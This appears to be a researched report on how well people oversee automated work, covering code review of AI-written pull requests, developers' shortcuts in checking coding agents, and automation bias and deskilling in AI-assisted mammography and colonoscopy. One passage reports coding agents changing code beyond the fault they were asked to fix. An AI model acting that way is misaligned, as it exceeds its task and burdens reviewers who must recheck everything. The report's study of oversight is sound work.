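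The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The counts in the table are rough, calculated by applying the shares that He and colleagues report to 100 pull requests before the increase and 310 after it.

| Review received | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
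| A person commented | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. These figures show less written feedback but, as with permission prompts, approvals alone don't prove that people read less closely.

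The study measured elapsed time, not time spent reading. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-created took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered because more of them bypassed this kind of review.

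*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand changed lines also fell in open-source projects for AI research and development. They fell for all types of pull request, including those with no detectable AI use. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

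### How well reverts measure missed faults

As human review decreased at the company, the share of code changes that were reverted declined slightly overall, and it did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some harm to quality.

A missed fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Undiscovered security holes and working code that will be hard to modify cause no reverts. Developers may also be more inclined to repair faults instead of reverting changes now that an agent can write the repair quickly. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and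 1.4 times for reverts. He and colleagues did not have the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

These estimates also show that the share of pull requests that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. If pull requests grow 1.8-fold and reverts 1.4-fold, the share falls by about a fifth, but the team has 40% more changes to undo. Output rose steeply in early 2026 and the data ended in April, so faults in the newest code had little time to surface.

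The developer-level figure has another weakness, because He et al. counted pull requests that were themselves reverts. A developer's share therefore reflects how often that person undid a change, possibly a colleague's, and not how often the team undid that developer's own work.

He and colleagues also checked whether a pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging it. This happened after 45.5% of pull requests, too often for each fix to indicate a missed fault. Bug fixes and new features were both more common after AI-created changes, by nearly the same margin, so the developers seem simply to have been busier. Planting faults would measure more directly how often reviewers catch them.

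### The arithmetic of review capacity

Suppose a team receives 20 changes a day and spends 15 minutes reviewing each, or five hours in total. If agents raise the number to 40, the team has three basic options.

| Response | Review hours per day | Minutes per change read | Changes unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reading everything at the same pace | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Read everything twice as fast | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
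| Keep the pace and stop after five hours | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The reviewing workload may grow faster, because changes can also get longer. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If reading time grew in proportion, each change would take about 26 minutes to review, and all of them together would take more than 17 hours.

Whether to hurry or to skip changes depends on how much accuracy the reviewer loses by hurrying. Say two of the 40 changes are faulty and the reviewer, at the normal pace, spots 60% of the faults in the changes they read. Reading a random half of the changes catches 0.6 faults a day on average. Reading all 40 at double speed catches more if the reviewer still spots over 30% of the faults. But if the team can pick out a riskier half that contains 1.5 of the two faults on average, reading only that half catches 0.9, and the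 hurried reviewer must spot over 45% to catch more.

Teams can also have an AI reviewer do some of the reading, but this doesn't necessarily leave less work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects on the code-hosting site GitHub adopted the site's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made their reviews faster. But respondents who used AI for review were slightly more likely than those who didn't to report difficulty keeping up with the volume. This doesn't show that the tools caused the difficulty, because reviewers who were already overloaded may have been more likely to turn to AI.

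### Is review the bottleneck?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%. The gains were smaller at later stages, with pull requests rising by about 150%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

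Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for missing human effort. In their model, if the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and the effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

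(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when its input rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

Review is one form of this human effort, but developers also decide what to build, fit changes together and prepare releases. The figures do not separate these tasks, so they cannot show how much of the loss is due to review. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single repair. Some limits lie outside programming. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the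 four.

In the model, AI output that needs human review has no value until someone has reviewed it. But the company that He and colleagues studied still merged 85% of its pull requests at the end of the period, down from 91% earlier, although people had reviewed a smaller share of them. The shortage of reviewers limited how much code people checked more than it limited how much the company merged.

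### Shortcuts in checking an agent's work

The programmer who assigns a task to an agent often checks the result before any colleague sees a pull request. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they do this. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed what it produced. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

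Developers found an agent's code harder to review than their own because they had not thought it through by writing it themselves. An agent asked to fix one fault might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each attempt.

Many reviewers paid less attention to the code once they had agreed on a good plan, because they assumed that the agent had followed it. But reviewers cannot tell from a plan, even a good one, whether the agent carried it out.

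Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with guaranteed good tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But good tests are hard to guarantee. Tests check only the cases that someone included, and if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code, one misunderstanding can affect both.

Some developers skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd. Others showed automation bias, trusting the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge its output. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Reading every line is not enough if the reader cannot recognise a fault. Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different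 mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of material rather than laziness. Developers varied their effort. One read and approved every line of code for larger systems, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. We cannot know from the interviews how many faults developers missed because of the shortcuts. Twelve of the 17 participants also worked for the same technology company as the researchers.

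### How reviewers describe the work

A colleague who reviews a pull request cannot assume that its author has checked it carefully. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's changes less rigorously, but one interviewee said that every pull request now needed the same scrutiny as an intern's work.

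| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agreed or said more | Disagreed or said less |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Review is mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Review focuses on design and purpose | 71% | 14% |

Reviewers' shift towards design and purpose may be an improvement if tools reliably handle the details. It may also happen because reviewers have no time for details, and the interviews support both explanations. Only about 9% of invited developers took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

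Interviewees also doubted that their feedback had much effect on the agents. One had blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later. In the survey, however, more people said repeated mistakes had become less common than said they had become more common. The remedies respondents found most useful were more organisational support for review and moving work back to authors, for example by having them check a change before submitting it.

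### Hours spent checking AI work

The median respondent in that survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review. That figure includes reviewing human-written code, so it doesn't measure time spent checking AI-written code alone.

The Work AI Index, a survey of office workers, is broader still. The Work AI Institute of the software company Glean published it with university researchers in June 2026, and the blogger rawveg reports its figures in *Botsitting*. Six thousand office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising it, correcting its mistakes and cleaning up afterwards. Checking is only part of those 6.4 hours. Newport adds in *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken* that workers did not count all the time they spent waiting for agents when they estimated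 the 11 hours.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools that made the agents' activity easier to see and by monitoring the agents' workflows instead of reading every output, which the report calls "meta-work".

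## Reading mammograms for hours, with and without AI

Missed cancers in breast screening are easier to trace than missed faults in code review, because cancer registries record cancers found later. Researchers can therefore measure how well people spot rare faults during hours of repetitive work. The largest such studies predate the use of AI in screening, so their participants judged X-ray images rather than a machine's output. Screening programmes have since started using AI, and several studies compare results with and without it.

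### What a reader does

England's breast screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. Staff take four X-ray images of each woman, two of each breast. Software groups the women examined on one machine in one day into a batch, typically of about 35. A reader works through the batch and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Two readers judge every woman's images, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements.

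A second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 examinations and found that adding a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 and the share of women recalled from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Nearly all the images are normal. Readers in England find cancer in about nine women per 1,000. In Norway the figure was 6.3 in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). The median Norwegian reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41. The protocol for an English trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as highly skilled, pressurised and repetitive, but often not intellectually challenging. Hovda and colleagues estimate, however, that these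 readings take up only about 9% of the working time of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres, who also examine recalled women and patients with symptoms.

Mammogram readers in England get unusually good feedback, as Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) describe in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. Readers must read images from at least 5,000 women a year, take part in the clinics that assess recalled women, compare their results with their peers' and complete a yearly test set. Their centres also hold monthly reviews of the cancers found between screening rounds.

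### Reading the same batch in opposite orders

The 2016 trial was based on the concern that readers' attention fades during a batch. Two readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so both would be least attentive for the same women's mammograms. If one read the batch in reverse, each would be fresh for the mammograms the other read last, and the pair should find more cancers.

Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women, to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers could tell when they were reading backwards, so both went backwards through some of the same-order batches. This kept them from working out which group a batch was in. The pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. Recall rates were also nearly identical, at 4.14% and 4.17%.

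As individual readers worked through a batch, their cancer detection rate stayed level, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the fortieth.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, though, which may be too short for fatigue to show. Many readers go straight from one batch to the next, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024, counting how many women each of the 360 readers had assessed since their last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without a recorded decision. At the median pace of 36 seconds per woman, assessing 200 women takes two hours.

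| Women read since the last break | Share recalled | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

These recall rates start lower than the trial's 6.4% because the later analysis leaves out the first woman after each break and adjusts for age and previous screening. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would be 28,400 women. Cancer detection showed no statistically reliable change over the 200 women.

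In the trial, recall rates and reading times fell whether readers started at the top or the bottom of the list. This helped to rule out the explanation that women with clearer images tended to be at the end of the list, because recalls would then have risen for readers who started at the bottom. Readers who choose long sessions might also be faster and recall fewer women in general, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis for sessions of different minimum lengths and found the decline every time.

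Breaks partly reversed the fall in recalls. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of their first session of the day, and about 4.7% when they resumed after a break of 20 minutes or more. The rate then fell again, so a woman's chance of being recalled depends slightly on how long ago her reader took a break.

### A change of threshold

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the readers' decision threshold rose while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stayed the same. They use a model of the prevalence effect in which people also end each search sooner, which would fit the shorter reading times. Readers with a higher threshold should miss some cancers, but perhaps only a few if they start by recalling women on very faint signs, since most of those women are healthy. Experienced readers can also take in a good deal at first glance, which may limit how much more they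 miss by searching for less time.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a Norwegian study of 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists, did find that radiologists flagged fewer cancers later in a batch. Between the 10th and the 200th woman, the number of cancers flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, while the number of healthy women flagged fell from 54 to 39 per 1,000.

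At the 10th woman, the Norwegian radiologists had a hit rate of 88.6% and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy women. By the 200th, they wrongly flagged 3.8%. If only their threshold had moved, the hit rate would have fallen to about 85.5%, according to the bell-curve calculation from the worked example on decision thresholds. Backmann and colleagues estimated that it fell to 84.8%, so a change of threshold accounts for about 3.1 of the 3.8 percentage points lost.

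The English and Norwegian results are also closer than they first appear. In the English data, the odds of detecting a cancer fell by an estimated 0.2% for every five additional women, or about 8% over 200 women, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The English data are therefore consistent with no loss, but also with a loss as large as Norway's, which was 10%.

Backmann and colleagues had weaker checks on their result, because nobody had reversed the order of the images. At some centres, staff seem to have told readers about suspicious cases and the readers examined those first, which left fewer cancers for later in the batch, so the analysis leaves out the first three positions. It also counts a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist flagged it, so the figures omit cancers that both overlooked. Because the two usually read in the same order, these could include cancers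 that both reached late in a batch.

Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70, while Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers do several sessions of up to 200 women if they wish.

### Why mammograms differ from radar

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose three reasons why the readers did not show the usual vigilance decrement. First, a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a lapse of attention may only slow the reader down, whereas a wartime radar operator who looked away for a few seconds could miss a signal for good. Second, readers choose when to rest. Third, they may care more about finding a cancer than laboratory volunteers care about watching a clock hand. They also cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace and showed little decline unless the workload was high, although European rules limit airport screeners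 to about 20 minutes of continuous viewing.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe no mammography experiment that has separated these explanations. Readers who feel tired can also take a break, so the figures for the 200th woman come from readers who felt able to continue. Those figures are better evidence for letting readers set their own hours than for requiring anyone to read 200 women's mammograms in a row.

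People can also answer permission prompts at their own pace, yet testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so self-pacing alone may not be enough. The amount of material per decision seems to matter too. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports a training study in which accuracy tended to worsen when people read more than 50 scans in a batch, and each of those scans has more images than a mammogram.

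### AI in the German worklist

Germany also uses two readers, and sends a woman's images to a consensus conference if either reader finds them suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that added AI to this arrangement at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The AI company Vara made the system and employed some of the researchers.

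| AI's assessment | What the radiologist sees | Share of examinations | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely to be cancer | A "normal" tag in the list of examinations | 59% | 16 seconds |
| Uncertain | No advice | 39% | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | No advice at first, then a "safety net" warning if the radiologist finds nothing | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

The safety net is a form of cognitive forcing: if radiologists call an examination normal that the software classed as highly suspicious, the software marks the suspicious area and asks them to reconsider. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software classed 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious and showed 2,233 warnings. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led them to recall 541 women and find 204 cancers, about one in eight of the cancers found in the group. They rejected the other 1,156, and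 only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI. Recalls were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that might never have become dangerous, so not all of the extra detection is clearly a benefit. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically reliable.

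Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, which biased the comparison. They could see the "normal" tag before choosing, and some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program. The harder cases therefore tended to end up in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to adjust for this. Without the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The result is credible, since it held up in several alternative analyses, but it depends on the adjustment much more than the result of a randomised trial would.

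The reading times are hard to interpret for a similar reason. On average, radiologists spent 43% less time on examinations tagged as normal than on the others. The tag may have made them look less carefully, but images that are easy for the software are probably also easier for people. The study could not time readings without AI for comparison.

### One reader in place of two

Sweden's MASAI trial avoided these problems by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every examination.

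Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, because finding more cancers at screening is of limited value if just as many dangerous ones appear afterwards.

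*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did, but it did not establish a decrease. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly received a clear result. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

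*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains in Denmark's programme, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, with fewer false positives and a third less reading. However, extra follow-up examinations can take up the reading time saved. Hovda and colleagues calculate that replacing one of the two readers of each mammogram in Norway with AI would save about 3.3 full-time posts nationally, but that follow-up examinations would take up more staff time than that if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5%.

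### What happens when the AI is wrong

AI assistance looks much less favourable in experiments that supply wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

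| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

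The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice. No patient depended on the answers, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged them to trust the system. A wrong rating also may not change a patient's care, since the two lowest BI-RADS categories for a completed reading both mean no sign of cancer. The table compares mammograms with right and wrong advice, but does not show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 without AI. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs further testing.

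A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, also tested readers without AI. Ten English screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those 14, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

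In these cases, the readers looked at slightly fewer points per second (0.44 versus 0.47) and for slightly less time. These differences are small compared with the drop in the hit rate. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, although the reported averages are not enough to confirm this.

When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's images, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when they worked alone. The tool showed a suspicion score out of 100 beside each mark, and in one published example the scores on a healthy woman's images were 35 or lower. Perhaps a low score reassured readers about something that would otherwise have led them to recall the woman, but the same reassurance would be harmful if the patient had cancer.

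Results from real screening also suggest that readers are willing to overrule an AI alarm. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers at one British centre reviewed the mammograms of 1,345 women whom only the AI had flagged. They recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer, and dismissed over half of the flags after checking the women's earlier mammograms.

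Readers may dismiss the AI's flags too readily. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, doctors in consensus discussions recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% of the radiologist-only group, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* This suggests that the doctors demanded stronger evidence when only the AI had flagged a woman. It doesn't prove they were wrong to do so, because cancer may have been far less common among the women they didn't recall.

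### How both findings can be true

AI can improve a screening programme even if readers tend to follow its mistakes, provided it seldom makes them. Suppose a reader working alone finds 71% of all cancers, but with AI finds only 39% of the cancers it fails to mark, as in the eye-tracking experiment. To make up for the loss, the reader must find more than 71% of the cancers the AI marks.

| Cancers the AI misses, out of 100 | Extra cancers the reader misses among them | Gain in hit rate needed on the other cancers |
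|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 percentage points |
| 35 | 11.2 | 17.2 percentage points |

The last row matches the experiment, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers because the researchers chose many cases that it had got wrong. With a more accurate system, a modest improvement on the marked cancers is enough.

Screening programmes also arrange the work differently from the experiments. In PRAIM, radiologists gave their own opinion before any AI warning appeared, and a second radiologist read the same images. MASAI kept two readers for the most suspicious examinations. In the experiments, each reader saw the AI's advice while deciding and had no colleague to catch mistakes.

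Programme averages can still hide a weakness in the cases where the AI is wrong. PRAIM allows a rough check, because the software assessed every woman's images, including those that radiologists read without the AI viewer. Among examinations the software tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (0.23 per 1,000). The lower rate with AI would be expected if the tag led radiologists to overlook cancers. But they sent about 5% of these examinations to the consensus conference in both groups, so they were not simply accepting the tag. The number of cancers is small, and the groups are hard to compare because radiologists switched between viewers.

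It is also unclear how readers will behave after years with AI. Eisemann and colleagues say their data come from a learning phase and expect that behaviour might change with familiarity. An editorial on the eye-tracking experiment, quoted by AuntMinnie, also calls for research on how radiologists' use of AI changes as they gain experience. Readers will get little practice at catching cancers the AI misses. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found one cancer for roughly every 7,700 examinations tagged as normal. Someone who read 5,000 women's images a year, the English minimum, would come across such a case about once every two and a half years.

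## Doctors' skill after months of working with AI

Radiologists need to be able to read a mammogram unaided to catch the rare cancers that the software misses. Any permanent reviewer similarly needs to be able to do the task without the machine, to spot its errors and take over when it fails. Bainbridge expected this skill to fade without practice. Researchers have measured this effect most directly in colonoscopy, where some clinics use AI for some procedures and not for others.

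### How the software marks polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while checking the bowel wall for growths called polyps. The doctor looks especially for adenomas, the polyps that can develop into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one and whether to remove it.

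The software can analyze only what the camera shows, so it cannot draw a box around a polyp in a fold of the bowel that the doctor leaves unexamined. It also draws boxes around many things that are not polyps. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, cite counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per procedure, most of them brief. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, the doctors who do these examinations. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every box, mid-career doctors treated the software as a backup, and most late-career doctors had stopped using it. Doctors with the same equipment may depend on it to very different degrees.

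The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed, so the rate, unlike a hit rate, also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites another randomised trial, designed to resemble everyday practice, which found no benefit.

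### Unaided detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had begun to use AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction, between 8 September 2021 and 9 March 2022. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

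| Procedures | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its size is very uncertain.

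### Did AI cause the fall?

The examination date determined which of the later patients had AI, but no similar rule determined which patients came earlier and which came later. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After adjustment for sex and age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later patients than in the earlier ones. The age adjustment was coarse because it used only two groups, under 60 and 60 or older. The reason for the examination was also unknown for more than a third of patients.

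Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Perhaps these extra patients were healthier in ways that age and sex do not capture. The doctors may also have hurried, although their total workload may not have grown if the new patients replaced screening patients. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would have helped to show whether they hurried.

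The result also depends heavily on a few people. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women's procedures account for about two thirds of the drop in detections. Detection fell at all four centres, but most at the two that started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

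The detection rate with the software on is the hardest figure to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone. An earlier trial found that the same software raised detection by a relative 20% or so. With similar patients and undiminished skill, AI should have lifted the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the doctors reached only 25.3%. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would be lower both with and without the software, as it was. A general loss of vigilance could have the same effect. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because working with it makes doctors worse at the unaided procedures used for comparison.

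Even if AI was responsible, these doctors can hardly have forgotten what an adenoma looks like, because they had decades of experience and still did almost half of their procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while detection software was running, and this might become a habit that persists when the software is off. A change of habit would have the same outcome for patients as a loss of ability, but it may be easier to reverse.

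Critics raised most of these points in the same journal. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, they also objected that two other measures did not fall significantly. The first, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, is weak evidence against the study because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a relative drop about as steep as the main result. The second is stronger evidence because doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about six per 100 colonoscopies. Any decline in detection therefore seems to have involved less dangerous growths.

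In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably handles part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

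### Norwegian and Japanese results

A trial in Norway has since followed doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three clinics. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, because this does not require laboratory results.

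| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection differed reliably between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors had more time to learn, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. AI also did not help the experienced group. If they gave it little attention, like the late-career doctors in Canada, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

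Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that a loss of unaided performance may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The trial cannot confirm this, because nobody measured the Norwegian doctors' unaided performance during the AI phase, and it may never have dropped.

A Japanese hospital is a closer comparison with Poland because it installed the software in half of its examination rooms, and its doctors worked both with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed them from January 2021 to December 2023. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved further and the others showed no significant change. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according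 to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). A slow decline could appear over three years, but ordinary learning could also hide it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, notes that some of the software's developers were on the research team.

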